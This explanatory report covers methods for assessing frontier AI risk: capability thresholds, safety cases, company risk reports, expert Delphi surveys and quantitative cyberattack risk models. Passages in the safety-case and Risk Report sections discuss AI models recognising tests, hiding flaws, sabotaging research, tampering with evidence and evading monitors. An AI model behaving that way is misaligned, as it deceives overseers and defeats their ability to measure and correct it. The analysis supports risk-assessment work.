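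There is good reason to use capability as an early warning, but the tests for it are not fully settled. In a critique of a US proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even help with cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case a low score would no longer show that a model lacks the ability.

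Several of Google DeepMind's thresholds partly combine capability and risk by requiring that the capability would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company therefore has to judge the expected harm as well as measure the capability. Using risk models to calculate that harm explicitly is a separate, newer method.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. It can cover what a capability threshold leaves out, because it has to address the safeguards and the setting as well as the model. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

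Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to write code for its next model and wants to show that the agent won't hide a flaw in it. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common kinds of argument. For an inability argument, the developer would use test results to show that the agent can't hide a flaw from reviewers. For a control argument, the developer would accept that the agent might try, but show that other systems and people check every change. For an alignment argument, the developer would present evidence that the agent is unlikely to try.

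Anthropic expects arguments that a model will not commit sabotage to rely heavily at first on the model being unable to do so. As models improve, developers will need more evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the models' tendencies. Once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers also have to consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

A safety case with three arguments can be weaker than it looks, because all three can fail for the same reason. If an agent recognises tests and behaves well only during them, it could mislead both the people measuring its ability and those studying its tendencies. It might also evade monitors that developers checked with similar tests.

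In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

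### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company therefore rates risk as well as capability, but it does so in words, and the policy's section on what a report must contain does not tie those words to a scale of probabilities.

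The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists four threats and reports that the ratings for two of them rose, though neither went above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence. Models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests that the tests can no longer measure the limits of their abilities, which weakens the evidence for that rating.

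The other rating that rose concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the reason can be traced through the premises. Anthropic's threshold describes models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such a weapon. Its safeguards include classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges, and Anthropic expects few people to be able to get around them. If the classifiers run and are hard to evade, individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

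But from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic left the classifiers off for 133 million chats by contractors. It hadn't noticed this gap when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026. When it disclosed the gap in August, it also revised the earlier rating. The gap made one premise partly false, though it doesn't mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon.

The verbal rating doesn't show how much this mattered. Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of the dangerous requests they screen. If 1% of all dangerous requests come from unfiltered chats, about 6% get through instead of 5%. If 20% come from unfiltered chats, 24% get through, almost five times the original figure. A company could describe both cases as a move from "very low" to "low".

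Combining several verbal claims adds to the uncertainty. Suppose someone argues that a model is "somewhat likely" to have a harmful goal, "unlikely" to then attempt sabotage, and that monitors are "very unlikely" to miss the attempt. One reader might take these to mean 30%, 10% and 1%, and another 50%, 33% and 10%. The second reader's figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" are at the top of the IPCC's ranges for those terms.

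| Reader | Harmful goal | Attempted sabotage | Monitors miss it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Second | 50% | 33% | 10% | 1.65% |

The two readers agree with every sentence, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 55. If the sabotage would kill 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 3,000 for the first reader and 165,000 for the second. The steps may also be linked. A model that has hidden a harmful goal throughout its training may be better than average at evading monitors, so perhaps both readers' figures for the last step should be higher.

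Describing risk in words makes it easier to publish an argument when nobody knows the probabilities, and outsiders can then look for weak premises. Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

Outside reviewers can see more than the public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk, although the trust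 can also ask for one.

### SaferAI's grades for the frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI grades how well companies' frameworks follow risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power. Its graders, Stelling and colleagues, sorted 65 criteria into four dimensions. The table shows the median score of the 12 companies in each dimension, and the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best-scoring policy on every criterion.

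| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification covers classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and modelling the steps from a risk to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks. They commit to testing for dangers already on their lists, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but not to an open-ended search for others.

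The imaginary company scores lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk to accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, partly because many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, such as appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods still in development.

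The imaginary company's overall score is 54%, which is the average of its four scores if each dimension counts for a quarter. With those weights, a company that made no effort to identify risks could in theory score 75%, although the other three dimensions are of little use for a hazard that nobody has listed.

The grades are also based on companies' promises rather than their conduct. They involve subjective judgement, so other graders might score the same policy differently. Policies can also change after they are graded. Anthropic's 34%, the highest overall score, predates the version of its policy in which it stopped promising to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors do.

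### A proposal for a federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, would replace the companies' separate grades with a single public scale. It argues that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

Under the proposal, NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

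The scale is modeled on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has four biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles and the work it does with them. At the highest level, researchers handle viruses such as Ebola inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits.

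Both systems consider the hazard first and the safeguards second, as capability thresholds do. A common scale would make companies' grades comparable and prevent a company from setting itself an easier threshold than its competitors. It would still grade capability rather than risk, unless the levels also accounted for who can use a model. It would also cover fewer harms than the EU Code because it would leave out manipulation.

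Defining the levels may be the hardest part, because a model's ability to help an attacker has no unit of measurement comparable to the weight of plutonium, and it can change when someone gives the model a new tool. Anthropic modelled its own AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels. In 2026 it stopped basing its industry recommendations on them, saying it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough. The federal agencies would have six months to specify the tests and the safeguards.

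## What experts say when asked to rate AI risks

When a harm has no track record and no agreed test, analysts can ask experts how likely it is. Doing this in a structured way is called expert elicitation. In one such method, the Delphi method, researchers collect anonymous estimates, show the group its answers and reasons, and let everyone revise theirs. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to rate the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists risks without scoring them.

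### The panel and its task

Experts qualified for the panel with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers sent trackable invitations to 826 people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks, so their response rate is unknown. The final 272 experts came from 37 countries, although 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company. People who worry about AI have more reason to fill in a long survey about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than experts in general.

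Panellists rated only the categories they said they knew. On average they claimed expertise in about eight of the 24, and the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. A malware specialist therefore didn't have to guess about carbon emissions, but each rating comes from people who chose to work on that danger.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers and the written comments, with summaries by an AI model. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, so keeping a rating took no effort. By the end, 58 people had dropped out and 214 (79%) had completed all three rounds. The final averages are too high if those who left were more sceptical than those who stayed, and too low if they were more worried.

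For each category, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic), covering the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. They rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for acting.

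### The highest ratings

The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity. The last column comes partly from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

| Category | Panellists with expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
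| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own panel and recalculating the average, so the intervals show how much the average depends on who happened to take part. If every panellist had answered 20%, the interval would have no width, even if the true chance were 1%.

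MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers calculate average severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability, so the example answer above comes to 3.25. This treats an ordinal scale as if its steps were equal, although each full band of financial loss is about a hundred times the one before. A guaranteed loss of $50 million scores 3, and so does an even chance of losing $500,000 or $5 billion, although the expected loss is 50 times as large.

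The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would drop false information from the top five, because environmental harm and misaligned AI were both rated at about 17%.

Panellists rated every category as less severe on average under pragmatic mitigations, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five categories still had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Panellists were given only a one-sentence description of the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues kept it short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored people on a number they could not interpret. They concede that different experts probably imagined different policies. One panellist wondered how much bias there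 was in lowering an estimate by a round 5 or 10 points.

A separate question let all panellists, whatever their expertise, choose up to three categories that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. That could be because people outside a field notice different dangers, or because they care about harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

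### A million deaths or $100 billion

Panellists used a severity scale that covered ten kinds of harm. The table paraphrases three of them.

| Level | People | Money | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Interference in elections |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
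| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Worldwide collapse of democracy |

The catastrophic level starts at either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which puts the value of a life at $100,000. Governments use much higher figures when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

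At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to losing $13.7 trillion, which is 137 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The threshold is equivalent to about 7,300 deaths. Such values were designed for road safety and similar small risks, and other countries use lower ones, but even at $1 million per life, a million deaths would be ten times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

The scale also weighs deaths against money inconsistently. The top of the substantial band implies about $1 million per life, and the top of the severe band only $10,000. As a result, an accident that kills 500,000 people ranks below a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. A $50 billion loss falls between levels, because the severe band ends at $10 billion.

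That gap arose after a pilot with six experts. The catastrophic band originally began at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues learned in the pilot that some existing harms already exceeded this amount every year. They raised the threshold but did not add a sixth level, which they decided would make the survey too demanding. They acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

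Readers cannot yet tell from an answer such as 12.8% how much of it refers to mass death and how much to financial or political harm. A bank and a public health agency could both read the figure as a reason to add safeguards, when only one of them faces a large risk.

### Losses that have already happened

It is also unclear whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described it as one, but some panellists treat it as a total over five years. One puts the threshold at $20 billion a year ($100 billion divided by five) and says that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed it. Others say the same of scams. Anyone who reads the question this way should put the chance of catastrophe from fraud close to 100%, while someone who imagines a single enormous fraud might say 1%, so the average of their answers doesn't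 estimate the risk under either reading.

Published criticism of the study is sparse, but one objection concerns the same problem. When Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a commenter named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might have become involved in most of what people do without increasing the danger. Slattery has not replied in the thread. During the study, a panellist had raised a similar point, asking whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that would not have happened without it. For example, if criminals who used to write their own scam emails now use a chatbot, the first method counts all their thefts and the second counts only the increase.

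The answer affects what the study implies for policy. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and they cite guidelines for dams. Neil Thompson, a co-researcher, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the MIT Sloan announcement. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and nobody would license a dam with a 2% annual chance of killing a million people. But societies already tolerate large losses from cybercrime, and the study's catastrophic level includes both mass deaths and losses of that kind.

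### What "18 of 24" means

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), reported this as at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is correct as a minimum but easy to misread as a 10% chance of a million deaths.

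The percentages are average probabilities, not shares of the panel. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, on the project's own website, confuses the two by describing the bars in one chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although nobody had to choose a single level. An average can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% but the median, or middle answer, is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, so the count of 18 might be quite different if it were based on medians. The 10% line is also arbitrary. The interval for false information includes 10%, and Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could push some categories across it.

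The researchers warned against combining the 24 figures into one because the categories overlap. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon that causes an epidemic, the epidemic belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other harms, so the same epidemic could count in four categories if a company had rushed the model's release under a weak regulator.

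The table shows how much the overlap matters for the two categories with the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5% and 21.0%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe | 21.5% |
| The two are independent | 1 − (0.785 × 0.79) = 38% |
| The two never happen together | 21.5% + 21.0% = 42.5% |

With 18 categories, the range is much wider. If each category had a 10% chance of catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. The researchers did not ask directly for the overall chance of catastrophe, which they would have needed to do to get a single figure.

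### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A narrower question avoids many of these problems. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated how this chance would change if AI models reached certain levels of ability, and if governments or companies introduced certain safeguards.

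According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

| | Delphi panel | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any of ten kinds of catastrophic harm | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
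| Period | Five years to September 2030 | The year 2028 |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |
| Result | 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% |

The two results are compatible. A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 7% over five years, and the Delphi category also includes cyberattacks, other weapons and purely financial losses. Part of the difference may come from comparing a mean with a median.

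The biological forecast is easier to use because it includes a baseline, which Grilo found missing from the Delphi study, and measures harm in deaths. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. At $13.7 million per life, preventing that increase would be worth about $16 billion a year. A government could compare this figure with the cost of, say, checking every order for synthetic DNA, which it could not do with an average severity of 3.49.

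A conditional forecast still doesn't isolate what AI causes. A world in which models match virologists by 2028 may also have cheaper laboratory equipment, and a forecaster could include the effect of that equipment in the 1.5%. The narrow question also doesn't help with scoping power centralisation or false information, for which nobody has found an event that is as easy to define.

### What makes expert estimates more reliable

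A useful test of a question is whether somebody who knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "More than 100,000 deaths in 2028" nearly passes, though people might still argue about whether an epidemic was human-caused, as they do about the origin of Covid-19. Somebody who knew the future would still have to ask what counts as "civilisational-scale intangible impacts", which is part of the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe.

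Training helps with a different kind of mistake because it can teach forecasters to start from how often similar events have happened and to check that their answers are consistent. For example, an epidemic with over a million deaths can't be more likely than one with over 100,000.

Experts are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Researchers can check this with questions whose answers they already know. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer such questions with ranges, and those who do better get more weight in the final estimate. Suppose two experts each give twenty ranges, and are 90% sure of each one. If 18 of the first expert's ranges contain the true value but only 10 of the second's do, the second is overconfident and should get less weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise experts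 could do well by making most of their ranges extremely wide. The Delphi averages give everyone equal weight, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

Feedback between rounds can correct misunderstandings and bring in facts that only a few people know. It also makes people agree more, whether or not they are right. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested whether language models helped novices with molecular biology in a real laboratory. Once the forecasters knew the results and had seen each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably. The trial was good evidence about novices in a laboratory, but it couldn't show whether the new estimates of epidemic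 risk were closer to the truth.

### Whether experts on AI risk are calibrated

There is little evidence that experts' estimates of AI risk are accurate, and some evidence that they are not. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, and these figures cannot both be right. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway, because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical categories apart. They also found their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that would treat estimates of 1% and 10% as consistent.

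Superforecasters' records don't settle the matter, since they come mostly from questions about politics and economics that were resolved within a year or so. Both groups in the biological study also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most participants expected models to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. People who misjudge how fast a technology is improving may also misjudge its risks, and here the error would make their baseline too low.

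Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If no epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, although the second forecast puts the risk five times as high. Even ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence for the lower forecast, because that outcome is 97% likely at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% likely at 1.5%.

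The Delphi estimates are large enough to check sooner. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of reaching September 2030 without a catastrophe would be only 15%. The categories are not independent, so five years without a catastrophe would be weaker evidence against the panel's estimates than this figure suggests. Scoring the forecasts would also require agreement on what counts as a catastrophe, including whether five years of AI-assisted scams would qualify.

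## How quantitative models of AI risk work

An expert who gives one probability for a catastrophe has to combine many smaller judgements mentally, and nobody else can check them. A quantitative risk model lists the steps that lead to the harm, puts a number on each and calculates the overall risk from them. Many of the numbers still come from experts, but readers can dispute them one at a time and see how much each affects the result.

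### Fault trees and event trees

Quantitative models of AI risk build on two kinds of diagram from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its causes, which it joins with logical gates. An AND gate means that every cause has to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Suppose a criminal wants to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. The criminal has to get into the network AND run malicious software there. To get in, the criminal can deceive an employee, which works 20% of the time, OR exploit a flaw in the company's website, which works 30% of the time. If the criminal tries both and they are independent, both fail 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, so the chance of getting in is 44%. If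 the software then runs half of the time, the attack succeeds 22% of the time.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE gate for attackers who must commit to one route. If a failed attempt would alert the company, the criminal might try only the website, and the chance of success would fall to 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

An event tree runs in the other direction, branching forward from an initial event. The table uses fictional figures to show what might happen after an employee opens a malicious attachment.

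| Does security software block it? | Do staff notice in time? | Do the backups work? | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (90%) | | | No damage | 90% |
| No (10%) | Yes (50%) | | A few infected computers | 5% |
| No (10%) | No (50%) | Yes (80%) | A day of lost work | 4% |
| No (10%) | No (50%) | No (20%) | Permanent loss of files | 1% |

Both diagrams require analysts to know in advance how a system can fail, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI model. Current risk models of AI misuse partly avoid this problem by breaking down the attacker's actions instead of the AI's internal workings.

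### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues developed their method at SaferAI, the non-profit that grades companies' safety frameworks. Their method is meant to produce estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion of damage a year", whereas Wisakanto and colleagues place each pathway in a band of likelihood.

The modellers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep only those that are realistic, common in past incidents and likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks, a bias Murray and colleagues accept because they think entirely new kinds of attack are a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

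The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Modelers then divide the chance of success into smaller steps, working backwards from the outcome as in a fault tree. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI models. But each division can leave out a route to success that an expert would have included in an overall estimate. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

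The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, using past incidents, statistics and an expert's review. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, Murray and colleagues changed three of 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and real mistakes may be less obvious than planted ones.

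Next, the modellers choose indicators, measurable evidence of what an AI model can do. They prefer benchmarks because these are cheap and easy to repeat for each new model. An uplift study, which compares people's performance with and without AI, gives more direct evidence but costs more and soon becomes outdated. The modellers rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them.

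The fifth step links those tasks to the attack. For a given task, experts consider an AI model that can solve it reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but cannot reliably solve anything harder. They estimate how likely an attacker using that model is to complete each step of the attack. For each estimate, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. They discuss their answers and revise them, as in a Delphi study. When a new AI model comes out, the modellers can use its benchmark result with these estimates instead of asking the experts again.

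Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. It draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so it doesn't mix one expert's optimistic view of the attackers with another's pessimistic view of the damage.

### A worked example

The table applies the method to a fictional ransomware scenario.

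| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 30 |
| Getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Spreading to important computers | 40% | 50% |
| Encrypting the files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 10% | 18% |
| Successful attacks a year | 2 | 5.4 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage a year | $2 million | $5.4 million |

No single input rises by more than half, but the expected damage becomes 2.7 times as large because the increases multiply.

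If AI only led to more attempts, the expected damage would be 30 × 10% × $1 million = $3 million. If it only made attempts more successful, the expected damage would be 20 × 18% × $1 million = $3.6 million. Separately, these changes add $1 million and $1.6 million, but together they add $3.4 million. The other $0.8 million comes from the higher success rate also applying to the ten extra attempts.

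The same arithmetic shows what a safeguard is worth. If better separation between computers brought the chance of spreading back down to 40%, the expected annual damage with AI would fall by about $1.1 million, to $4.3 million.

### Uncertainty and dependence

Suppose the modellers are unsure about all five inputs in the scenario with AI, and each input has two equally likely values. There might be 20 or 40 attempts. The first and last steps might each succeed 50% or 70% of the time, and the middle step 40% or 60%. A success might cause $0.5 million or $1.5 million in damage. The average of each input is the same as before, and so is the average expected damage, at $5.4 million.

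But the 32 combinations range from $1 million to $17.6 million, and the middle half lie between $2.8 million and $6.3 million. Four of the 32 exceed $10 million, so a regulator whose limit is $10 million would see a 12.5% chance that the expected damage exceeds it. A Monte Carlo simulation produces the same kind of result by random sampling, which is necessary when the inputs can take any value in a range.

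The modellers can also see that they should research the damage per success before the chance of getting into the network. Learning the true damage would move the estimate to $2.7 million or $8.1 million, while learning the true chance of getting in would only move it to $4.5 million or $6.3 million.

These figures assume that the inputs vary independently. Suppose instead that half of the attackers are skilled and complete the three steps 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, while the others complete them 30%, 20% and 30% of the time. The averages are still 60%, 50% and 60%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 64.8% of the time and unskilled ones 1.8%, so the average success rate is 33.3% instead of 18%. The expected damage from 30 attempts is about $10 million, nearly twice the original estimate.

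Murray and colleagues address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Three-quarters of the attackers who get into the network are skilled, so the correct answers here are 60%, 65% and 85%. The method works if the experts account for this, but an expert who thinks of a typical attacker at every step will underestimate the risk.

Success can also attract more attackers. A reader commenting on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* asked whether attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, and whether defenders would then spend more to stop them. One of the modellers agreed, and said that assuming the parameters are independent is a limitation. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 26%, and attackers make 20 attempts in the first case and 40 in the second. The average chance is still 18% and the average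 number of attempts still 30, but the expected damage rises from $5.4 million to $6.2 million.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. The models measure only economic damage, so their results would not include a count of deaths from an attack on a power station or water supply.

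The evidence for the baselines came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. It had large gaps because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Sources also gave widely different values for the same statistic. An expert reviewed each baseline but saw the finished estimates first, which may have influenced the expert's own estimates.

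The researchers considered 24 benchmarks as indicators and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) attaches dollar values to its tasks, but Murray and colleagues found these an unreliable guide to difficulty. They instead had an AI model rank the tasks by difficulty and an expert check part of the ranking. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive people, although several of the modelled attacks begin with deception.

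In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The increase did not depend consistently on the attackers' skill, and no single one of the four factors explained most of it across the scenarios. To estimate how much each factor contributed, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the factors' increases. In the worked example, this method would attribute 41% of the increase to more attempts and 59% to greater success.

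The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the models estimated that AI reduced the risk. Part of the explanation was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. The rest was statistical. For quantities without an upper limit, the researchers use a distribution with this mean:

Mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range of $0.5 million to $10 million, which gives a mean of about $2.4 million. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of $1.2 million but a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million, its mean is about $1.3 million. The mean nearly halves even though the best guess rises. Murray and colleagues report that narrower ranges like this lowered several of their estimates.

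There is also some evidence against the espionage result. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. Attackers would be unlikely to rely so heavily on tools that mostly hindered them, although one campaign doesn't show that total losses rose, and the model covers only the most capable states.

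The models also assume that attackers have full access to AI and that defenders don't improve. If safeguards kept half of the attackers in the worked example from using AI, the expected damage would be about $3.7 million instead of $5.4 million. Defenders can also use AI to fix flaws. When Stanford CRFM tested five AI agents in 2025, one repaired 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, and another repaired 87.5% but exploited only 57.5%. Murray and colleagues left defence out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

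The October 2025 estimates are out of date. The best AI then solved only 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, and OpenAI's Astra has since crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. The estimates for an AI that solves every task may now be more accurate.

### Human and simulated experts

A panel of human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine models. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to assess ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of estimates required 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons. Murray and colleagues estimate that this work takes up to a month of part-time effort for one model.

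For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, including one who specialised in staging attacks to test companies' defences. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

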